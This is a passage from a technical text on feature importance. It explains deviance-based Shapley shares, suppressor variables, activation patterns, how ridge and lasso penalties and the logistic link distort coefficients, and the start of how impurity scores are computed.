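The deviance $D$ is twice the difference in log-likelihood between a model that fits every row perfectly and the given model. For ordinary linear regression, the formula gives the usual $R^2$, so the Shapley shares equal the LMG shares. For yes-or-no outcomes, it gives McFadden's $R^2$, which earlier work on dominance analysis used.

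For count data, the choice of measure affects the size of each predictor's share. Acemoglu and colleagues modelled the number of doctor visits with nine predictors, which together explained 22.1% of the deviance. Days of reduced activity accounted for 12.5 percentage points and illness for 4.2. With McFadden's measure, their shares in the same model were 8.8 and 2.9 points. The ranking is the same, but every share is about 30% smaller because even a perfect model of these data would score only 0.71 on McFadden's measure.

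Their analysis of car insurance claims shows why the total explained matters as well as the ranking. Among drivers with at least one claim, the type of car was the most important of 13 predictors of the number of claims and accounted for 30% of the deviance the model explained. But the model explained only 3.4% of the total deviance, so the type of car explained only about 1%. A Shapley division of the raw log-likelihood gave the type of car a score of 2.9, which doesn't show how little the model explains.

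## Large coefficients on variables unrelated to the outcome

A trader sells berries in ceramic bowls of different weights. Her scale shows the combined weight of the berries and the bowl, and she knows what each bowl weighs empty. A regression predicts the weight of the berries by subtracting the bowl's weight from the scale reading, so the coefficient is 1 on the scale reading and −1 on the bowl's weight. But unless she tends to put more or fewer berries in heavier bowls, a bowl's weight alone doesn't help predict the weight of the berries in it.

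The bowl's weight is a suppressor variable, a feature with no marginal association with the outcome that still improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. If the second of two standardized predictors has no correlation with the outcome, so that $r_2 = 0$, the formulas for correlated predictors become

$$b_1 = \frac{r_1}{1-r_{12}^2}, \qquad b_2 = \frac{-r_{12}\,r_1}{1-r_{12}^2}.$$

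If the first predictor is informative, the suppressor's coefficient is nonzero whenever the two predictors are correlated. The bowl's weight is correlated with the scale reading because the reading includes it.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned brain researchers about such coefficients. Researchers often train a linear classifier to tell two mental tasks apart from the readings of many sensors, and then take a large weight as a sign that the brain tissue near that sensor is involved in the task. In the paper's simplest example, one channel records the signal of interest $s$ plus a distractor $d$, such as the heartbeat, and another records only the distractor:

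$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

The difference $x_1 - x_2$ recovers the signal exactly. The best weights are therefore (1, −1), equal in size even though only $x_1$ contains the signal. A surgeon who relied on these weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue. The same weights are ideal for a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate, because only the accuracy of the predictions matters there.

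The problem also arises with measurements taken at different times. A classifier that detects the brain's response to a stimulus may subtract the reading from just before the stimulus, giving that reading a large weight even though the response had not yet begun.

### A suppressor with twice the weight

In another of their examples, a suppressor gets a larger weight than the informative feature. Two classes are equally common. The feature $x_1$ averages 1.5 in one class and −1.5 in the other, while $x_2$ averages 0 in both. Within each class, the features follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix

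$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1.02 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For normal classes with the same covariance matrix, the best weights are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}$ times the difference between the class means, which is (3, 0). The determinant is 1.02 × 0.15 − 0.30² = 0.063, so

$$\Sigma^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{0.063}\begin{pmatrix} 0.15 & 0.30 \\ 0.30 & 1.02 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 7.1 \\ 14.3 \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

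$x_2$ gets a weight of 2 because its noise is correlated with the noise in $x_1$. Within a class, $x_1$ falls by 0.30 / 0.15 = 2 on average when $x_2$ rises by 1. Adding $2x_2$ to $x_1$ cancels the part of the noise in $x_1$ that varies with $x_2$, which reduces the noise variance from 1.02 to 0.42. The correlation with the class label is 0.83 for $x_1$ alone and 0.92 for the combination. For $x_2$ alone, the true correlation is zero, and it was 0.04 in the sample that Haufe and colleagues drew.

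The factor of two partly reflects the features' units, because $x_2$ varies much less than $x_1$. Multiplying each weight by its feature's standard deviation gives about 1.81 for $x_1$ and 0.77 for $x_2$, which reverses the ranking. With two predictors, the formulas for $b_1$ and $b_2$ imply that the suppressor's standardized coefficient is $|r_{12}|$ times the size of the other one, so it can never be larger. But the suppressor's coefficient is still well above zero after standardizing, and in a model with more features, a suppressor can outrank features that are weakly associated with the outcome.

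### The activation pattern

A classifier's weights describe how to combine the measurements to estimate the signal. The surgeon needs to know the reverse, which is how strongly the signal shows up in each measurement. To find this out, Haufe and colleagues write each feature as a multiple of the model's output $\hat{s}$ plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the output:

$$x_j = a_j\,\hat{s} + \varepsilon_j .$$

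Taking the covariance of both sides with $\hat{s}$ removes the remainder and gives

$$a_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_j, \hat{s})}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{s})}.$$

The values $a_j$ form the activation pattern. For a linear model with weights $w$, the covariances are $\Sigma_x w$, where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the features across all the data. In the example with two classes, the difference between the class means adds 1.5² = 2.25 to the variance of $x_1$, so

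$$\Sigma_x w = \begin{pmatrix} 3.27 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.67 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The variance of the output is also 2.67, which makes the activation pattern (1, 0). The suppressor gets exactly zero.

The errors of a least-squares model are uncorrelated with every predictor, so a predictor's covariance with the prediction equals its covariance with the outcome. An analyst could compute the covariance with the outcome for each feature without fitting a model, as Haufe and colleagues acknowledge. For least-squares models, the remedy replaces a measure of conditional association with one of marginal association.

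The pattern is therefore misleading in the opposite way if the analyst wants to know what the model relies on. The ice-cream kiosk's model gave the thermometer a weight of zero, but the thermometer's covariance with the model's output is 9.1, almost as high as the 10 for the weather app, which the model uses. Weights and patterns carry the same information only if the features are uncorrelated, in which case each value in the pattern is proportional to the feature's weight times its variance.

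Outside linear models, the pattern can also miss features that matter. In the example where the outcome depends on whether two fair coins differ, neither coin covaries with the output of a perfect model, so both score zero. A feature whose effect rises and then falls can score zero for the same reason.

According to Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, newer methods extend the idea to non-linear models and give suppressors no credit under well-defined conditions. PatternGAM is for models that add up a curve for each feature, and PatternLocal, from *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), is for explanations of single predictions. But Martin and Haufe (2026) point out in *cc-Shapley* that these methods essentially still relate one feature at a time to the outcome, so they cannot reveal the importance of the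 coins.

### Which other scores credit a suppressor

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for the scores that many popular methods give a suppressor. The formulas are for two normally distributed classes, one informative feature, one suppressor and the best possible classifier.

The methods differ in the same way for the berries. The following scores assume that the berries and the bowls vary independently, each with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1 (in units of 100 grams).

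| Score | Scale reading | Bowl |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 1 | −1 |
| Permutation importance | 4 | 2 |
| Average absolute SHAP value, marginal | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| Average absolute SHAP value, conditional | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Slope of the partial dependence plot | 1 | −1 |
| Shapley share of $R^2$, submodels refitted | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Shapley share of $R^2$, one model | 1 | 0 |
| Slope of the M-plot | 0.5 | 0 |
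| FIRM | 0.71 | 0 |
| Activation pattern | 1 | 0 |

LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the predictions for nearby inputs. Its results are proportional to the regression coefficients, so it also assigns importance to the bowl.

Partial dependence plots and M-plots both show how the average prediction changes with one feature, but only the M-plot shows no effect for the bowl's weight. A partial dependence plot combines each value of the feature with all values of the others. When the bowl's weight increases by 100 grams, the scale readings stay the same, so the predicted weight of the berries falls by 100 grams. An M-plot averages only over rows where the feature has the given value. In rows with a bowl that is 100 grams heavier, the reading is also 100 grams higher on average, so the average prediction stays the same. FIRM, the feature importance ranking measure,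 is the standard deviation of the M-plot's curve, so it is also zero for the bowl's weight.

Conditional SHAP values also use realistic combinations of feature values, but they still attribute part of the prediction to the bowl's weight. They average over both orders in which the features can enter, and adding the bowl's weight after the scale reading changes the prediction. The bowl's score for a given row therefore depends on both the scale reading and the bowl's weight.

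The two results for $R^2$ differ because the analyst can compute $R^2$ for the smaller models in two ways. If she refits the regression for every subset of features, she gets the LMG shares, and the bowl's 0.25 is the average of 0 (entering first) and 0.5 (entering second). If she keeps the full model's coefficients, each feature's share is its standardized coefficient times its correlation with the outcome, the product that Grömping rejected. This share is zero for any feature uncorrelated with the outcome.

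Wilming and colleagues got a negative share for the suppressor in the refitted case because they scaled the weights to a fixed length instead of using least squares. True LMG shares are never negative. Martin and Haufe note that the zero from the single model holds only for that example and a particular approximation, so it is not a general property of Shapley values.

In Wilming and colleagues' formulas, permutation importance always ranks the informative feature above the suppressor, but it gives the suppressor a positive score whenever the noise in the two features is correlated. Common tests of whether an explanation is "faithful" would not reveal this problem, because they check whether the model gets worse when a feature is removed or scrambled, and removing or scrambling a suppressor does make the model worse.

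### How often suppressors rank high

Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, objected that the 2013 examples are special cases with weak signals. They used a five-minute recording, with 38 usable channels, from electrodes in the brain of a resting epilepsy patient. They divided it into 116 trials of two imaginary conditions and added an artificial signal to the trials of one condition, varying the signal's strength and the number of channels that received it. They therefore knew which channels were irrelevant, and the noise kept its natural correlations. They then trained two types of linear classifiers and ranked the channels by weight.

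Irrelevant channels seldom reached the top ten, especially when the signal was strong or present in many channels. The classifiers ranked irrelevant channels too high mainly when the signal was weak. Separate tests of each channel also flagged irrelevant channels when the signal was strong.

The result for strong signals agrees with the theory, because a suppressor has little to cancel when a feature has little noise. The result for widespread signals follows partly from the number of channels. If 30 of the 38 channels carry the signal, only eight irrelevant ones can enter the top ten. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda observe that typically only 2 to 20% of channels respond to a given condition in real recordings of this kind. They also concede that it is hard to know how strong and how widespread the signal is in a given data set. Their study suggests that high-ranking suppressors may be less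 common than the theoretical examples imply, but it used one patient's recording, and an analyst cannot use it to determine whether a particular large weight is safe to interpret.

### Must an important feature be associated with the outcome?

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) proposed that a feature must be statistically associated with the outcome to count as important. In their example, a disease is equally common in men and women, but the normal level of its marker differs between the sexes. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex, so sex gets a non-zero coefficient. A clinician who sees sex among the important features may wrongly conclude that it affects the risk of disease.

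Haufe and colleagues (2026) call this requirement the statistical association property and argue that importance scores without it cannot serve their usual purposes. An expert checking a model may reject a good one because it gives weight to a feature she knows is unrelated to the disease. A patient who wants to change the outcome may change a suppressor, which alters the prediction but not the outcome. *Feature salience* (2026) applies the argument to watermarks in images. A watermark that contains no information about the class may still get a high score because the model is correcting for it, so a high score does not by itself show that the model has learned a shortcut.

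Haufe and colleagues also question what it means for a model to use a feature. The trader's model predicts the weight of the berries exactly, so its predictions are independent of the bowl, but it needs the bowl's weight to achieve this independence.

Others think that a score should describe how the model uses its inputs. Scrambling the trader's list of bowls makes her predictions much worse, and she could not tell this from a score of zero. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) explains that a suppressor has positive permutation importance because it still provides information for prediction once the other features are known. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) makes a related argument about Shapley values, that some applications call for scores that describe the model and others for scores that describe the data.

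The same choice arises in fairness. Raskutti and colleagues show that different fairness rules require a protected attribute, such as sex, to be irrelevant in different senses. Demographic parity requires predictions to be independent of the attribute. A model that perfectly corrects the disease marker for sex satisfies this rule, but the correction requires using sex. The model therefore breaks a rule that forbids the prediction to change when only sex changes. A regulator applying the second rule needs a score that assigns importance to suppressors.

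The association requirement can also exclude a feature with a real effect on the outcome. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) gives the example of an exam in which doing the homework adds four points and attending a review session adds two. Half of the students attend the session, and a quarter of them did the homework, compared with three quarters of those who don't attend. Students who attend and students who don't therefore both average three points, so attendance has no marginal association with the result and its activation pattern is zero. The variance in points is 3, of which homework alone explains 2.25, and homework and attendance together explain all of it.

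Haufe and colleagues call association necessary for scientific discovery, but one of their examples contradicts this. They suggest that researchers hope to find diseases caused by a complex interaction of unknown genetic factors. If the interaction works like the two coins, no single factor is associated with the disease, so requiring association would exclude every factor. The requirement is reasonable when readers will take a score as a sign of marginal association, but it is too strict as a general definition of importance.

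Their broader proposal does not depend on it. They want developers to find out what users need to know, state this as a formal problem, and only then design a method and test it on data with known answers. They accept that users need different things. For example, a developer who wants to delete unused inputs needs a list of every feature the model uses, including suppressors.

### Adding causal knowledge

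Attending the review session and weighing the bowl are both uncorrelated with the outcome, but both have non-zero coefficients. Attending the session is a cause of the outcome, while weighing the bowl only affects a measurement. The coefficients cannot show this difference, just as they cannot show whether the number of rooms determines floor area or the reverse in the rent example.

Martin and Haufe therefore use causal knowledge. They explain suppression through colliders, which are variables with more than one cause. The scale reading is a collider because both the berries and the bowl affect it. If the scale reads 500 grams for several filled bowls, the heavier bowls contain fewer berries, so holding the reading fixed creates an association between bowl weight and berry weight that did not exist before.

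In their medical example, a patient eats breakfast before a diabetes test, although the doctor asked her not to. Her blood glucose $G$ depends on the carbohydrates $C$ in the breakfast (in grams), on whether she has diabetes ($Y = 1$) or not ($Y = 0$), and on random noise $U$:

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U.$$

Diabetes affects 15% of patients, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. After a breakfast with 20 grams of carbohydrates, a patient with a glucose reading of 125 has about a 96% probability of diabetes. After 100 grams, the probability is close to zero because the breakfast explains the high reading. Ordinary Shapley values therefore give large breakfasts negative scores, as if they protected against diabetes.

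The proposed alternative, cc-Shapley, still averages a feature's contributions over all subsets of the other features, but it treats those other features as set by an outside intervention rather than observed. Setting a patient's glucose artificially would give no information about her breakfast or whether she has diabetes, so breakfast gets a score of zero. Information about breakfast still raises glucose's score, because a glucose reading is more informative when the doctor knows what the patient ate.

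The method gives zero to any feature that has no open causal connection to the outcome, but a feature can receive credit without being marginally associated with the outcome. If students skip the review session because they did the homework, the benefits of attendance and homework can happen to cancel, so that attendance shows no association with points. Attendance still keeps its Shapley credit because it affects the points.

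Martin and Haufe also simulated data in which a high body mass index (BMI) raises the risk of diabetes. Ordinary Shapley values gave high BMI a negative score, while cc-Shapley gave it a positive one. In real measurements of eight proteins, one protein, PKC, had a slight positive association on its own with the predicted protein, but its ordinary Shapley scores were mixed or negative. Its cc-Shapley scores kept the positive direction.

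For the protein data, researchers already had a diagram of which protein affects which. Most analysts don't, and Martin and Haufe acknowledge that obtaining a valid one often takes expert knowledge. The method also requires fitting two models for every combination of a feature and a subset of the other features, so it is impractical for more than a few features without approximations that they did not study.

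## How penalties and the logistic link change coefficients

Least squares has no unique solution when a data set has more predictors than rows, and its estimates are unstable when predictors are strongly correlated. Analysts therefore often add a penalty on large coefficients and minimize

$$\text{mean squared error} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_j |\beta_j| \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_j \beta_j^2 .$$

Ridge regression penalizes only the squares of the coefficients, the lasso penalizes only their absolute values, and the elastic net penalizes both. A well-chosen penalty often improves predictions on new data, but it also changes the coefficients that an analyst might read as importance scores.

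### How far each coefficient shrinks

If the predictors are standardized and uncorrelated, the penalty acts on each coefficient separately. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, give the rules. If $b$ is the least-squares coefficient,

$$\hat\beta_{\text{ridge}} = \frac{b}{1+\lambda_2}, \qquad \hat\beta_{\text{lasso}} = \operatorname{sign}(b)\,\max\!\left(|b| - \tfrac{\lambda_1}{2},\, 0\right).$$

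Ridge shrinks every coefficient by the same proportion. The lasso subtracts the same amount from each and stops at zero.

| | First predictor | Second predictor | Third predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Ridge, $\lambda_2 = 0.5$ | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Lasso, $\lambda_1 = 0.4$ | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |

Neither rule reverses a ranking, but the lasso changes the ratios. The first coefficient is twice the second under least squares and ridge, but four times the second under the lasso. The third predictor's lasso coefficient is zero even though the predictor explains 1% of the outcome's variance, so a zero coefficient does not show that a predictor is irrelevant.

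With correlated predictors, the penalty can change rankings and signs. For two predictors, ridge replaces the least-squares equation $r_1 = b_1 + r_{12}b_2$ with $r_1 = (1+\lambda_2)b_1 + r_{12}b_2$, and does the same for the second predictor. Applied to the rents in the city and the suburb, the penalties give these coefficients:

| | City: floor area | City: rooms | Suburb: floor area | Suburb: rooms |
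|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with rent | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Least squares | 0.50 | 0 | 0.72 | −0.28 |
| Ridge, $\lambda_2 = 0.5$ | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Lasso, $\lambda_1 = 0.2$ | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |

Ridge gives rooms a positive coefficient in both places, even though flats in the suburb with more rooms are cheaper than others of the same size. Zou and Hastie explain that ridge acts as if the predictors were less correlated than they are. Here it treats the correlation of 0.8 as 0.8 / 1.5 = 0.53 and then shrinks the resulting coefficients. A very strong ridge penalty makes the coefficients proportional to the predictors' correlations with the outcome, which measure marginal association.

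A ridge coefficient therefore lies between a measure of conditional association and one of marginal association. Analysts usually choose $\lambda_2$ by how well it predicts held-out rows, so the balance depends on the noise and the number of rows, not on what they want the score to measure. The penalty also weakens suppressors. In the berry example, the bowl's standardized coefficient is 0.71 times the size of the scale reading's under least squares, but only 0.47 times with $\lambda_2 = 0.5$.

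### Identical columns

Suppose the city's data contain two identical columns for floor area, and the model has no other predictors. Any two coefficients that add up to 0.5, including 1,000 and −999.5, are a least-squares solution, because all such pairs give the same predictions. Which of these pairs is favored depends on the penalty.

Ridge splits the coefficient equally between the two copies because it penalizes squared coefficients. The squares of 0.25 and 0.25 add up to 0.125, while those of 0.5 and 0 add up to 0.25. With $\lambda_2 = 0.5$, each copy gets a coefficient of 0.20, whereas a single column would get 0.33. Recording the area twice therefore makes each column look 40% less important, although the two coefficients add up to 0.40, slightly more than the single column's.

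The lasso penalty is the same for every split of the total coefficient between the two copies, as long as the parts don't have opposite signs. With $\lambda_1 = 0.2$, the two coefficients must add up to 0.4, and the penalty is the same for 0.4 and 0, for 0.3 and 0.1, and for 0.2 and 0.2. The lasso excludes splits with opposite signs, such as 0.5 and −0.1, because their absolute values add up to more. An analyst could therefore find that either copy has all the importance or none, depending on the software's search procedure.

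The elastic net restores the equal split between identical predictors, because its squared penalty is smallest when the split is equal. Zou and Hastie proved that any strictly convex penalty produces this equal split. They also proved that when the elastic net gives two predictors coefficients of the same sign, the difference between the coefficients has an upper limit proportional to $\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}/\lambda_2$, where $\rho$ is the predictors' correlation. At a correlation of 0.99, this limit is a tenth of its value at zero correlation.

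Exact ties are rare outside duplicated or discrete data. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (2012) shows that if the features come from a continuous distribution, the lasso almost always has a single solution, but that solution can be quite different in another sample.

### Why the lasso selects different features in different samples

As an analyst lowers the lasso's penalty from a very high value, features enter the model one at a time, starting with the standardized feature most correlated with the outcome. A near-copy of that feature then has little left to explain, so it usually stays out until the penalty is much lower. Chance mostly determines which of two near-copies has the higher correlation in a given sample.

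Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, proved this for a simple case in which two features measure the same hidden variable with a little noise, and a third, unrelated feature has a slightly weaker effect on the outcome. In large samples, one of the two noisy features almost always enters the model first, each with a probability of about one half, and the third feature enters second.

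This is a problem for stability selection, a popular method that fits the lasso to many random halves of the data and scores each feature by how often the lasso selects it. The two near-copies score about 0.5 each and the weaker feature scores about 1. Faletto and Bien also simulated 200 rows with ten near-copies of an important hidden variable, ten features with weak effects and 80 noise features. Many of the weak features scored higher than the near-copies, although any near-copy would have been the best single predictor. Faletto and Bien propose counting how often the lasso selects at least one member of a group of correlated features. This restores the group's rank, but the analyst has to know or estimate the groups.

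Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2025), in *A Stable Lasso*, measured the instability of the lasso's gene selection in data on 60 mice and 22,575 genes. They fitted the lasso to 100 random halves of the data and computed a stability index, which is 1 if every half gives the same selection and about 0 if the selections agree no more than by chance. The highest index at any penalty strength was 0.054. At the strength they chose, only one gene passed their selection-frequency threshold of 20%, and the lasso selected it in 35% of the halves.

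Nouraie and colleagues' own method first ranks the genes by a score that allows for correlation, then reduces the penalty on the highest-ranked ones. Stability rose to 0.85, and the method selected one gene in 100% of the halves and another in 88%. Part of this gain arises because they computed the ranking once from all 60 mice and used it in every half. They acknowledge that fixed weights can also make a method select the same irrelevant features repeatedly. In their simulations, the most stable variant of the lasso was very poor at finding the right features.

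Selections are unstable partly because many different lists of features predict about equally well. Haury, Gestraud and Vert (2011), in *The influence of feature selection methods on accuracy, stability and interpretability*, selected 100 of 12,065 genes to predict relapse in four breast cancer datasets. Their preferred classifier scored a patient who relapsed above one who did not with probability 0.63 when the lasso or the elastic net chose the genes, and 0.62 when the genes were chosen at random. A gene's absence from such a list is therefore weak evidence that it is unimportant.

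Medical researchers nevertheless use selection frequencies to choose between correlated predictors. *Development and validation of a machine learning-based predictive model for early outcomes*, a study of surgery for lymphoedema, included two measures of severity with a correlation of 0.67. The lasso kept one in 83.4% of 1,000 bootstrap samples and the other in 61.3%, and the researchers cited this as support for retaining the first. By contrast, *Clinical and Laboratory Prediction of Histopathologically Complicated Acute Appendicitis* warns against using such frequencies to rank predictors, partly because several of its predictors were correlated. C-reactive protein, a standard marker of inflammation, had a selection frequency of only 34%, possibly because other measurements carried similar information.

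### Penalties make units matter for prediction

Changing a predictor's unit changes the predictions of a penalized regression but not those of plain least squares. Suppose rents fall by 50 euros per kilometre of distance to the station, and the distances have a standard deviation of half a kilometre. Their variance is 0.25 in square kilometres or 250,000 in square metres. For a single predictor with variance $s^2$, ridge multiplies the least-squares coefficient by $s^2/(s^2+\lambda_2)$. With $\lambda_2 = 0.25$, the coefficient shrinks to −25 euros per kilometre if the data are in kilometres but hardly changes if they are in metres. Distances in kilometres are smaller numbers, so they need a larger coefficient to give the same predictions, and ridge penalizes larger coefficients more.

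The usual remedy is to standardize all features before fitting, but other ways of rescaling can give different results. Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, fitted the lasso to four data sets, dividing the features either by their standard deviation or by their largest absolute value. In one data set, the five features with the largest coefficients under the first method all had coefficients of zero under the second.

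Standardizing also makes the lasso shrink the coefficients of rare yes-or-no features more. Suppose a lift and a river view each add 100 euros to the rent, but half of all flats have a lift and only one in a hundred has a river view. Their standard deviations are 0.5 and about 0.1. If the two features are uncorrelated, the lasso subtracts $\lambda_1/2$ from each standardized effect, or $\lambda_1/(2s)$ in euros, where $s$ is the feature's standard deviation. With $\lambda_1 = 20$, the lift's coefficient falls from 100 to 80 euros, while the river view's falls to zero.

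Larsson and Wallin show that dividing yes-or-no features by their variance instead of their standard deviation removes this difference for the lasso, while ridge requires dividing by the standard deviation. No power of the variance works for the elastic net, so they adjust the penalty strengths for each feature. These corrections make the estimates for rare features more variable, because the penalty no longer keeps them close to zero.

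### Removing the lasso's bias

The debiased lasso tries to undo the shrinkage so that analysts can compute confidence intervals and p-values. It estimates how much of each feature's effect remains in the lasso's errors and adds that amount back:

$$\hat\beta^{\text{debiased}} = \hat\beta^{\text{lasso}} + \frac{1}{n}\, M X^{\top}\big(y - X\hat\beta^{\text{lasso}}\big).$$

Here $X$ holds the features and $M$ approximates the inverse of their covariance matrix, which separates the effects of correlated features. When the features are uncorrelated and standardized, $M$ is the identity matrix. In the shrinkage example, the lasso reduced the first predictor's coefficient from its least-squares value of 0.60 to 0.40. The correction adds back the 0.20 and restores the other two coefficients to 0.30 and 0.10.

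With more features than rows, the sample covariance matrix has no inverse, so debiasing needs an approximate inverse and further assumptions. *Debiased Estimators in High-Dimensional Regression* (Smith, 2026) repeats some of the simulations from the 2014 paper by Javanmard and Montanari that proposed one version of the method. In these simulations, the confidence intervals reliably contained the true coefficients, and false positives stayed under control.

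Other simulations are less favourable, especially when features are correlated. In one scenario with 100 features in *Debiased Inference via Posterior Corrections for High-Dimensional Regression* (2025), the interval for a coefficient whose true value was 1 contained that value only 59% of the time. *Inference in High-dimensional Linear Regression* (2021) tested the method on features that were all equally correlated, which violates one of its assumptions. The intervals worked well for features with no effect but were systematically off for features with real effects, which are the ones an importance ranking should get right.

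The method also works poorly for logistic regression and other generalized linear models. Xia, Nan and Li (2020), in *A Revisit to De-biased Lasso for Generalized Linear Models*, found that it left too much bias and gave unreliable confidence intervals. When features outnumber rows, the inverse information matrix in these models generally lacks the many near-zero entries that the theory requires. Their alternative inverts the matrix directly and performed well in simulations, but it is meant for data with many more rows than features.

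Even perfect debiasing recovers only the coefficient that an unpenalized regression would estimate with unlimited data. That coefficient still depends on units, measures conditional association, and is nonzero for suppressors.

### Odds ratios

Logistic regression predicts the probability $p$ of a yes-or-no outcome through the odds, $p/(1-p)$:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_p x_p .$$

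Raising $x_1$ by one unit multiplies the odds by $e^{\beta_1}$, the odds ratio. A probability of 0.5 means odds of 1, and a probability of 0.9 means odds of 9.

Many analysts penalize logistic regression without intending to. According to the documentation for *LogisticRegression* in the Python library scikit-learn, the default is a ridge penalty with `C=1.0`, where `C` is the inverse of the penalty's strength. Setting `C=np.inf` switches it off. According to the development notes for scikit-learn's *Version 1.10* (2026), that version replaces `C` with `alpha`, equal to 1/`C`, but keeps the same default strength. The default penalty shrinks coefficients less as the number of rows grows. If the analyst does not rescale the features first, the shrinkage also depends on the features' units.

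The logistic link changes coefficients even without a penalty. For example, a driving school gives extra lessons to a random half of its learners, and half of each group also practises at home. The pass rates are as follows.

| | No extra lessons | Extra lessons | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practise at home | 50% | 90% | 40 points | 9 |
| Do not practise at home | 10% | 50% | 40 points | 9 |
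| All learners | 30% | 70% | 40 points | 5.4 |

A logistic regression with extra lessons as the only predictor gives an odds ratio of 5.4 and a coefficient of 1.69. Adding home practice raises the odds ratio for extra lessons to 9 and the coefficient to 2.20. Home practice is unrelated to extra lessons, so it does not confound their effect, and in a linear regression the coefficient would stay the same. The logistic coefficient changes because odds ratios are non-collapsible, meaning the ratio for a whole population need not be an average of the ratios in its subgroups.

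Mood's *Logistic Regression* (2010) explains this by assuming an unobserved score behind each outcome. For example, a learner passes if her skill on the day exceeds a threshold. Because skill is unobserved, it has no natural unit, so the model fixes the variance of the unexplained part at 3.29. Coefficients therefore measure effects relative to the unexplained variation. Adding home practice to the model explains some of that variation, so the coefficient for extra lessons grows even though their effect on skill is the same.

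Mood simulated data with two unrelated predictors and a true coefficient of 1 for the first. When she left out the second, the average estimate for the first was 0.95 if the second's true coefficient was 0.5, 0.84 if it was 1, and 0.61 if it was 2.

Omitting unrelated predictors does not change how the included ones rank by effect size within a model, but it makes comparisons of coefficients between models unreliable. Blood pressure may have a larger coefficient in one hospital's model than in another's only because the first model's other predictors explain more, even if its effect is the same in both. Suppressors are also harder to recognize. In a linear regression, a coefficient that grows when the analyst adds another predictor can be a sign of suppression, but in a logistic regression it may grow only because less variation is left unexplained.

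Buis (2015) disputes that this makes odds ratios unsuitable in the talk *Logistic regression: Why we often can do what we think we can do*. Mood herself accepts that neither kind of odds ratio is inherently wrong. The odds ratio of 5.4 compares the pass rates of whole groups, while the odds ratio of 9 comes closer to the effect on an individual learner, whose home practice is fixed.

### Average marginal effects

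Mood recommends also reporting effects on the probability. The slope of the predicted probability with respect to feature $j$ is $\beta_j\,\hat p(1-\hat p)$, which is steepest at a probability of one half. The average marginal effect is the mean of this slope over all $n$ rows:

$$\text{AME}_j = \beta_j \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat p_i\,(1-\hat p_i).$$

For a yes-or-no feature such as extra lessons, analysts instead usually average the difference between the predicted probabilities with and without it. This average is 40 percentage points whether or not the model includes home practice. In one of Mood's simulated data sets, adding an unrelated predictor raised the first predictor's coefficient from 0.63 to 1.01, while its average marginal effect barely changed, from 0.143 to 0.142. *Logistic regression* (Mood, 2017) reports a widespread change in how researchers present their results.

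Average marginal effects do little to improve feature rankings within a model. For numeric features, each effect is the coefficient multiplied by an average that is the same for every feature, so the ranking is identical to the ranking by coefficients. Like coefficients, average marginal effects depend on the features' units and change if the analyst omits a predictor that is correlated with the others.

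Average marginal effects also depend on how common the outcome is. In another of Mood's simulations, a predictor with a coefficient of 0.5 had an average marginal effect of 0.074 when half of the outcomes were positive and 0.006 when 98% were. A feature can therefore look much less important in a group where nearly everyone has the outcome, even if its effect on the odds is the same. The average also hides differences between people. A feature may barely change the probability for someone already close to 0 or 1, but change it a lot for someone near one half.

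In Mood's simulations, ordinary linear regression on outcomes coded 0 and 1 gave almost exactly the same average marginal effects as logistic regression, so an analyst who needs only the average effect may not need logistic regression. Linear regression would also avoid the default penalty in scikit-learn's logistic regression, which shrinks the coefficients and therefore usually distorts the average marginal effects calculated from them.

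## How impurity scores are computed, and why they favour features with many values

A decision tree does not depend on a feature's units, because splitting flats at 500 metres from the station gives the same groups as splitting them at 0.5 kilometres. Impurity scores therefore avoid the scale problems that affect regression coefficients. Their main weakness is that they favour features with many distinct values, even when those features are unrelated to the outcome.

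### The mean decrease in impurity

Suppose ten learners at the driving school take their test, and five pass. The usual measure of impurity for classes is the Gini index,

$$i(t) = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of class $k$ in node $t$. It equals the probability that two rows drawn at random from the node, with replacement, belong to different classes. For the ten learners it is 1 − 0.5² − 0.5² = 0.50.

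The algorithm now separates the five learners who practise at home from the five who do not. Four learners in the first group pass, but only one in the second does. Each group has a Gini index of 1 − 0.8² − 0.2² = 0.32, so the split reduces impurity by 0.18.

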